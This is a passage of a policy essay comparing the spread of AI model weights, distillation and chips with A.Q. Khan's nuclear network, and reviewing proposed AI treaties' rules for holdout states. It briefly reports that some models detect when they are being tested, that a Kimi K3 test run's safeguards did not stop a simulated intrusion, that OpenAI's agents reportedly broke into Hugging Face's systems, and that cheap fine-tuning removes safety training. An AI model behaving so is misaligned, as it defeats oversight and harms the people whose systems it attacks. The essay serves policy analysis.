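| Methods and data | Code, training recipes, datasets | Almost nothing | Chips and skilled staff | Publications, or a similar model months later |
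| People | Experience | Years of training per expert | Chips and colleagues | Job changes and travel |
| Chips | Hardware | The full price of each chip | Electricity, buildings, software | Shipments, power use, large data centres |

### Open release of weights

Companies already publish the weights of powerful models. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and is one of the largest open-weight models ever released.

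Moonshot had commercial reasons to give K3 away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that doing so could spread the model far beyond the company's own computers and help it compete with American developers who keep their weights private. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, adds that the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The company's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to draw customers to its cloud service. Khan may have similarly used his bomb design as an incentive to buy centrifuges. If a holdout's companies worked like this, ordinary competition could spread its technology without any official deciding to help a foreign government.

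Open-weight models are now very widely used. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, instead gives 3 billion as the cumulative total on all platforms. It puts Qwen's 2026 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at about 2.045 billion, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The council's version is more plausible because it explains where both numbers come from. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the site's downloads over a year. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

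Downloads are a poor measure of how far advanced AI has spread. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Kimi K3 is at least 2,800 times the size of those small models. Research papers are better evidence that people use open models for serious work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among papers on language models that relied on a single model family in 2026, 44 per cent used an open-weight one. Half of these used Qwen.

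This is a good guide to what onward transfer by a holdout could look like, since a holdout that wanted to spread a model would only need to let one of its companies upload it. But none of this is itself onward transfer by a holdout, and American companies publish weights too, including those of Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Private transfer and theft

A government that wanted to help only one ally could send it the weights privately. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 2.2 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link, and a second copy would take another 2.2 hours. At the same rate, Kimi K3 would take a little over six hours. By contrast, Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges required roughly a million parts, and a second customer would have needed another million. Firms in 13 countries worked on Libya's order,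 but almost two years after the Malaysian factory signed its contract, Libya still had no rotors.

The recipient of model weights would also get a finished product. Engineers with centrifuge plans still have to build the machine, and Libya's took three years to test even one that arrived assembled. Getting weights to work on suitable chips is fairly routine. Sharma reports that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out.

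However, the size of model weights makes them harder to steal over a network. The files that Swiss police first seized from the Tinners came to a little over a gigabyte, about a thousandth of the size of a trillion-parameter model. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the computers holding its weights to one megabit a second, stealing one terabyte would take about three months, which would give its security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. The limit would not stop an insider who could carry out a disk, or a transfer the government had approved.

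Model weights have already leaked. Meta shared its first Llama model's weights with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. China's government seems to take the risk seriously. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that China's commerce ministry had discussed treating the leak or theft of advanced models as a potential national security offence.

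Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a model had been stolen or deliberately given away. Pakistan's government could plausibly blame Khan for the Libyan sales, but it had trouble explaining how centrifuges reached North Korea while its air force was flying there. A government that secretly shared a model could say that a spy or a disloyal engineer had copied it, and no missing files would contradict this.

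### Paid access

A holdout could also keep its weights and sell access to the model. This is closer to selling enriched uranium than to selling centrifuges, because the customer gets the product but has to come back for more. The seller can cut off a customer who misbehaves. It also needs chip time for every answer, so it can't supply everyone who asks.

The company running the model sees every request, but foreign governments generally do not. American officials know something about how Chinese firms use American models because American companies keep the records. If a company in a holdout state sold a dangerous service abroad, foreign intelligence agencies might see the payments and the encrypted traffic. To learn what customers were doing, they would need the company's cooperation or a source inside it.

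A customer with paid access can also use it to distill a model of its own, which the seller cannot switch off.

### The American charge of distillation

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

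This resembles how Khan acquired his technology, not how he sold it. According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through resellers called "transfer stations", which hid who was asking and got around geographic limits. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider saw the whole pattern. Pakistan's buyers used front companies and split their orders for the same reasons. A single request to a chatbot can look ordinary, as can a single order for inverters.

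The agencies recommended that American companies pool what they know about suspicious accounts. Nobody did this for Khan's suppliers until British customs officials saw the pattern in 1978. The agencies also suggested subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of distillation, which means training another model on those answers. Urs Tinner says he similarly altered Libya's centrifuge parts.

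China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, quotes the ministry's spokesperson calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

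The commerce ministry had taken the same position in July, when American officials first accused Moonshot over Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. Beijing's attitude to distillation may also depend on who is doing it. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the ministry has discussed heavier criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models.

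Independent researchers have doubted parts of the American case. In July, before the advisory, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Just Security called the allegation "technically weak" and quoted Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report* and thought Claude Fable 5 had appeared too late to have had any effect as a teacher. The agencies nevertheless wrote in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. They may have had intelligence that Lambert lacked, but intelligence about who sent the requests would not answer his objection about timing.

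The advisory also contains a mistake about dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but three of them came out later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the end of September. R1 first appeared in early 2025, but the agencies could have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case only the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone, including Moonshot, could have downloaded.

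Most of the available counts of distillation exchanges come from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American AI, lists more than 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The paper warns that nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would have yielded about 1.2 billion tokens, less than the roughly 4 billion that researchers needed to distil R1 into smaller models.

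The evidence of distillation is fairly strong for MiniMax and Alibaba and thin for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek could have taken more from other companies. It is unclear how much distillation helped. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. SCSP concedes that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not show that distillation caused it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Some large-scale distillation very probably took place, but the agencies' claim that it is the core of six companies' work goes well beyond the public evidence.

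They also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That doesn't mean the government ordered them to act, and the same distinction applies to Pakistan's generals. It is hard to hold a government to a promise when it denies all knowledge of what happened.

### Methods, data and people

Knowing how to train a model may be more useful in the long run than having one. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for the final training of the models they release. A rival that learned which experiments had failed could skip many of them.

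Some of this knowledge spreads without anyone's help. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, though the company had published limited information about it. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, several other companies followed within months. Just knowing that something works helps. Iran's engineers had the same advantage when they started with a centrifuge that had already run in Pakistan.

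Such hints have limits, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) still spend much more on experiments than on final training. A willing holdout laboratory could supply far more than a rival can guess from published papers, including its code, its training data and records of every failed run. These files need not be large. The 4 billion tokens used to distil R1 would take up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes each, which would fit on a memory stick.

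Experienced researchers can bring a holdout some knowledge that files leave out. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from leading companies to smaller ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral AI in France, but that the best-funded companies tend to attract the best people. It estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A government with enough money could compete for a few dozen researchers. The nuclear record suggests that hiring them would be worth the money, since Pakistan and Iraq got much further with visiting experts than Libya did with crates of equipment and discs of designs.

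Most current training schemes have more modest aims. Sharma reports that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has promised courses for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. American companies run similar programmes. These courses mainly teach people to use and adapt a supplier's products, which requires far less expertise than training a leading model. They would still make it easier for a country to use a transferred model.

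A foreign government could notice a group of researchers moving to another country, because researchers publish under their own names and often announce new jobs. It probably would not notice a two-week visit or a series of video calls.

Unlike a centrifuge, a capable AI model can help design its successor by writing code and suggesting experiments, which could make experts less necessary. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from this help "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to grow within a few years. If they do, someone who received the weights of a strong enough model would also get some of the skill they lacked. The argument that tacit knowledge slows the spread of weapons would then apply less to AI each year.

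### Chips and the next model

Files, data and advice are of little use without chips, but one copy of a large model does not need many. An Nvidia H200, a common chip for AI work, has 141 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H200s just to hold its weights, and some more to do useful work. A mid-sized company could afford that at roughly $30,000 a chip, and storing the parameters more compactly would lower the cost. But a few dozen chips could serve only a small number of people at once, and a government that wanted AI for its whole army or civil service would need thousands.

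Training a successor takes much more. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's model of January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train. If an H200 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, then 20 of them would need

5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (20 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 7.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or about 23 years. The owner of those chips would be roughly where Libya was with its first 20 centrifuges. It could operate the technology, but not on a scale that would let it build much.

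Smuggling could close much of that gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. They could do the computation for Kimi K2.5's final training run in about five weeks, and for GPT-5's in just over a year if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for that model is right. These figures leave out the experiments, which would take more computing than the final run. Still, one smuggling ring may have moved enough hardware in eight months to equip a respectable AI programme.

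It would not be enough for a programme at the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it doubts that copying and clever engineering can make up for a tenfold difference. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. A recipient could rent chips abroad instead of buying them, but only 30 countries had public cloud centres with suitable chips in 2024, and nearly half of those centres were in China and the United States.

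Chips are therefore the main bottleneck left once the files have spread, and the one best suited to export controls. Nobody can copy a chip by sending a file, and a large cluster needs a building, power and a steady flow of replacement parts. Foreign governments can also see some chip deals and react. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, as Sharma recounts.

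A holdout that made its own chips would be harder to contain, because it could supply the model, the machines to run it on and people to install them. Montgomery's description of proliferation as a star-shaped network with one hub would fit such a state better than it fitted Khan's business in its last years. The buyers would also stay dependent on the holdout. Sharma argues that countries adopting Chinese models depend less on the weights they already have than on the next release. If she is right, stopping a holdout's later transfers would still be useful after the first one, because its customers could not easily improve the model they had.

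Limiting access to chips does less to block modest AI abilities than leading ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year. Controls on large chip shipments would not stop someone from running a model with last year's abilities on a gaming computer.

### How open release differs from Khan's sales

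Companies publish open weights legally and want people to notice, whereas Khan needed false customers, repacked crates and bribes to keep his exports secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models explicitly avoids restricting open models after release. Sharma adds that an American ban on downloading them might not be lawful, so Congress has restricted them only in government systems and contracts.

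This openness removes the opportunities that eventually exposed Khan, because there is no ship to divert to Taranto and no middleman to recruit. But outsiders learn about the technology immediately. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, was published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. By contrast, inspectors did not see what Libya had bought until years after the deliveries began.

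Governments can also stop future releases, though not past ones, and Beijing has been considering doing so. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* explains that the measures could enter China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. In early September, Sharma described them as still under consideration. China is the largest source of open models, but it evidently sees reasons to hold some back. France similarly held back some nuclear exports before it joined the NPT.

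Unlike Khan's centrifuges, open models also do a great deal of good. Most countries cannot train a large model. Gomes, an adviser to Brasília's district government, argues that open weights let them adapt existing models and run them on their own computers, without sending their data abroad. Southeast Asian developers have built regional models on both American and Chinese open models. Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

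These benefits make open release look more like the civilian nuclear help that Article IV of the NPT encourages than like a black market, but Fuhrmann found that civilian help also made weapons more likely to spread. Open weights carry a similar risk, because people can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. Gomes cites research in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undo the safety training of a commercial model. That model's weights were private, but its owner let customers pay to retrain it, so keeping weights private is not a complete defence. The owner can withdraw that service, whereas *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, stresses that a developer can never recall weights it has published.

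Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. Pakistan's history partly supports him. Its buyers learned to smuggle to evade export rules, but those rules also delayed its bomb. A restriction on open weights could likewise be worth having even if some people got around it, as long as it covered only the most dangerous models.

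Published models also become outdated quickly. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In April, the American testing centre CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open model was four to seven months behind in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. These estimates come from different tests, so they do not show a clear trend, but all are well under a year.

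In July, Kimi K3 was still noticeably weaker at hacking than the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it finished the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

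A lag of a few months is useful if defenders get the better models first and use the time to fix their systems. They do not always do so in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

A technology's age matters much less when the task stays the same. Iran could build an enrichment industry from the outdated P-1 centrifuge because better centrifuges did not make uranium harder to enrich. An old model's skill at breaking into software loses value as people repair the software, but a model that could give real help in making a dangerous pathogen would be just as useful for that after better models came out.

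## What proposed AI agreements would do about onward transfer

A dangerous model can stay useful to its holder for years, so members of an AI agreement would need to know what to do if a holdout gave one away. Four proposals published between 2024 and July 2026 address states that stay outside an agreement. Three rely mainly on limits to chips and computing power, and the fourth concerns checks on research. None sets out terms for letting an outsider keep its model in return for a promise not to share it, or explains how members could check that promise.

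### Rules for states that do not join

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council. Members would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites open to inspectors.

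Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. They could still rent computing power to outsiders, because inspectors would be monitoring the rented chips. Article XII would let a member use sabotage, chip seizures or military strikes against any country working towards superintelligence, member or not, normally after trying sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A country that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

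These rules would not allow a tolerated holdout. Article II treats any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. The paper allows for one special case, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

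No article of the proposed agreement deals specifically with the transfer of model weights. Article VIII would forbid members to share prohibited research, including by teaching, publishing or hosting it, which would cover many training methods. Article I's general ban on activities that advance towards superintelligence might also cover some weights. But the proposal acknowledges that nobody can stop people using models whose weights are already public, and it would only limit further training of them.

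Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would send large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with an international agency's standards. A country that fell short could start buying once it complied. Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", places whose lax rules would attract AI companies as tax havens attract money. He models the agreement on the NPT's export rule, but his version is stricter because sales would depend on the buyer's overall regulation of its leading AI developers, not just on whether safeguards cover a particular sale.

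The two 2026 papers build on the draft treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign while some other countries, with weaker AI programmes, stay out, but proposes no rule on transfer. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to enforce or check a ban on certain research, most of which would apply inside member states.

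### Brokers, surplus chips and researchers

Companies in a dozen NPT members made or shipped parts for Libya's centrifuges, and most could say that they had not known what the parts were for. The chip proposals would fix much of this weakness. Belfield wants every advanced chip to have a unique number in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its main manufacturer, TSMC. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, even if it claimed not to have known what its customer wanted the chip for.

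AI chips are also easier to control this way than centrifuge parts were. Malaysian regulators could not tell from photographs what SCOPE had been making, but an inspector can recognise an AI chip by its unusually large, fast memory. Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

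Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips. They would also count surplus and broken chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. That second rule is sensible, because Khan's network sold P-1 centrifuges that KRL had discarded.

People would be harder to track. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on leading AI systems to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. A holdout that kept the work legal could hire some of the researchers who lost their jobs. Article IX of the draft treaty would let inspectors interview them and monitor where they work. The draft also cites a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying researchers to stay would probably work better than watching them, since Khan's European suppliers kept working for him for decades while intelligence agencies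 watched.

### Models leaving a holdout

Most of these controls track chips on their way to a holdout. Western agencies likewise watched what Khan bought more closely than what he sold. A chip registry would not record a model leaving a holdout. Belfield proposes letting regulators test models before release and building protection against theft into new chips. But the tests would bind only countries that had joined his scheme, and protection against theft would not stop a government that wanted to share its models.

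Members could do more at the receiving end. One of Scher's mechanisms would make chips run only models on an approved list. If it worked, a company in a member state that obtained a holdout's model could not run it on monitored chips. The nearest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher admits has a poor record. The mechanism would also not affect chips in another non-member state.

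Reagan's no-transfer condition included no way to check compliance, and the new proposals only partly solve that problem. Most of Scher's mechanisms require access to a company's staff, code or computers, which a non-member could refuse. For model weights, the paper recommends better company security and rules on release. It classes these as ways to prevent transfers and does not suggest that they would detect one. It also says that company security probably could not withstand a well-resourced state.

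Informants are more promising because they do not need their government's permission. Article X of the draft treaty would offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families, and would cancel any secrecy agreements they had signed. Scher also suggests paying them, citing an American financial regulator that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Frits Veerman, who reported Khan to his managers in the Netherlands, says they told him to keep quiet. An engineer in a closed country might still be unable to leave. The draft also only encourages members to look for dangerous AI work in non-member countries.

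### The response to a first transfer

The United States had no agreed response ready for when Pakistan passed centrifuges to someone else. Article XII would partly fix this, because members would know in advance which measures they could use and would agree not to retaliate against each other for using them. But its triggers concern attempts to build or deploy superintelligence. They might cover sharing restricted research, though members could disagree about whether they cover giving away a finished model.

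Under Article XII, a member also "may" act but doesn't have to. In the 1980s Washington had laws that could have cut off Pakistan's aid, but presidents kept finding reasons to waive them. The Executive Council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a call for sanctions on a country it needed, as both needed Pakistan in the 1980s. Other members could still act alone under Article XII, but few would risk attacking a country under American or Chinese protection.

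Finke would instead let members leave the agreement. In the paper's scenario, a non-signatory far behind the leaders obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and the fastest anyone has completed a leading AI facility is about four. Finke therefore recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead.

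The draft treaty's notice period is three times as long. A short notice period protects members from being overtaken, but it also means that one successful transfer to a non-member could start a race among the members. This has not happened under the NPT so far. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal, and it blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution, not the holdouts.

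### Whether members could tolerate a holdout

Tolerating a holdout would at least give members some continuing influence over it. Belfield points out that AI chips become outdated too fast to stockpile for long. A holdout that bought chips abroad would have to keep buying, and members could stop selling if it broke its commitments. The United States lost that kind of influence over Pakistan when it cut off aid in 1990.

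Members could also choose what to sell. Belfield describes chips with limited connections, which would be useful for many tasks but hard to link into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Another design would need regular signed permission from abroad to keep working, so members could slow or disable chips they had already delivered. These features would give members options between full supply and a complete cut-off. Belfield concedes that the features would also give the holdout a reason to develop its own chips.

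Force is a poor alternative once a model exists. Bombing a data centre could interrupt a training run, but it would not destroy a copy of the weights stored elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent for Article XII, but more than a year after those strikes, inspectors still could not account for Iran's enriched uranium.

The case against toleration also starts from the fact that nobody can recall a model after its release. A single broken promise could therefore cause a disaster. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who built it, so they would not rely on a promise at all.

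They also argue that limits on chips get weaker if research continues. By their figures, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's level each year. At that rate, in just under four years, a run that needs 1,000 H100s today would need only 16, the most that members could leave unmonitored. A tolerated holdout could legally do this research and publish it, which would undermine the agreement even if the holdout never shared any weights.

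A holdout that did not intend to share its models could also have them stolen. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level three should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a foreign intelligence service would take level four or five. Members also could not use chip supply to pressure a country that makes its own chips. Belfield expects the agency he proposes to consist of American allies and probably to exclude China, the largest source of open-weight models.

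The harm from onward transfer depends on what the model can do. The draft treaty's limit is deliberately low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, and many of their weights were public. A holdout that passed on one more such model would do little extra harm, so members could reasonably tolerate it and save their influence for something worse. Tolerance would be much harder to justify if the holdout had a model that was well ahead of anything public and could give real help in making a pathogen, unless inspectors had been present from the start.

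The Khan case suggests four conditions for tolerating a holdout from an AI agreement. A ban on transfer should name model weights, training methods and paid access to dangerous abilities, because the American condition left room to argue that centrifuges were exempt. The holdout's government should answer for any leak, whoever caused it, so that it could not blame a rogue engineer and then pardon him, as Pakistan did with Khan. It should also meet a security standard that outsiders could test. Penalties should start small enough that leaders would be willing to impose them, unlike the cut-off of aid to Pakistan, which Reagan waived.

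### Critics of the nuclear analogy and of restriction

Some scholars think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and collects the main objections to it. These are that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI.

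Belfield answers the objection that software is intangible by pointing to the training process. If trends continue, he writes, the largest training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent, which nobody could hide. But he concedes that the finished model may be as intangible as the critics claim. This concession matters more for onward transfer, which concerns the finished model, than for an argument about limiting training. Hatz likewise cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips but find no direct nuclear parallel to the release of weights.

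The critics are therefore right that members could not track models as the IAEA tracks uranium. Models are more like the designs that Khan's associates copied onto discs, but the parallel is imperfect because using those designs takes workshops and bomb material, while running a model takes only suitable chips.

Other objections are political. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, say the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. They think the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that was run by the two leading countries and denied chips to everyone outside it could seem just as unfair and push some countries to hold out. Belfield names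 the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent his scheme.

Gomes fears that restricting open-weight models would drive their users out of sight, but he still accepts the need for something like the IAEA. He considers having governments combine restrictions with subsidised access to monitored computing, which would keep more users in view. He prefers, however, to let the weights circulate and build checks into the chips, which would record training runs and limit any work they could not verify.

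His evidence that restrictions drive users elsewhere includes a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. The survey shows that bans are easy to ignore at work, but it is weak evidence of how governments would behave. His solution would also take time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure controls for chips, and existing chips would then have to be retrofitted or replaced. A holdout with its own chip factories could leave the controls out. Subsidised computing is the more useful part of his argument here, because it would give poorer countries a reason to join, as the NPT's promise of help with nuclear energy did.

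### A non-member's promise

Suppose a country outside the draft treaty already owns 10,000 H100s. It trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the limit, and promises never to share it. Members decide to accept the promise instead of using Article XII. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, so the training would take

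10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or nearly four months.

Members would probably know about the data centre before the training ended. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, might or might not find one of 1,000, and would have great difficulty finding one below 100. A country with only 1,000 could still pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about twelve days, so members might miss a breach at a smaller site.

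Without the country's cooperation, members could watch the building, its power supply, new chip purchases and the movements of well-known researchers, but none of this would show whether somebody had copied the weights. If the country admitted inspectors, they could install cameras, control who carried disks out and limit outgoing traffic so that transferring a large model would take months. But inspectors who arrived after training could not rule out earlier copies, just as Swiss prosecutors could not be sure they had seized every copy of the Tinners' files.

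How quickly members discovered a breach would depend mainly on what the recipient did with the model. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Breach | Likely first sign | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| The country publishes the weights | The release itself | Hours or days |
| It sells access abroad | Payments, traffic or a customer's account | Weeks or months |
| It gives the weights to a state that offers a public service | Tests that show a sudden gain in ability | Months |
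| It gives them to a state that uses them secretly | An informant or intercepted messages | Years, or never |
| It helps another state train its own model | Construction of a data centre, or recruitment | Months, if the project is large |

Tests of a suspicious model would not be conclusive. Scher warns that researchers cannot yet reliably predict how capable a model should be from the resources used to build it, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. An unexpected improvement would justify an investigation, but the recipient could attribute it to a discovery by its own engineers.

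A country that secretly received a model might not need a cluster large enough to attract attention. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with some memory left to run it. The draft treaty would leave that cluster unmonitored even inside a member state. A much larger model would need more chips, and a government that wanted thousands of people to use it would need many more. Members would therefore have a better chance of noticing heavy use than the transfer.

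Khan's sales to Iran stayed hidden from inspectors for about sixteen years, but Iran needed most of that time to make the centrifuges work. The recipient of an AI model could be using it within days. Members would therefore have their best chance to prevent a transfer during the four months of training, when they could offer chips to the holdout in exchange for admitting inspectors before there was a finished model to copy.
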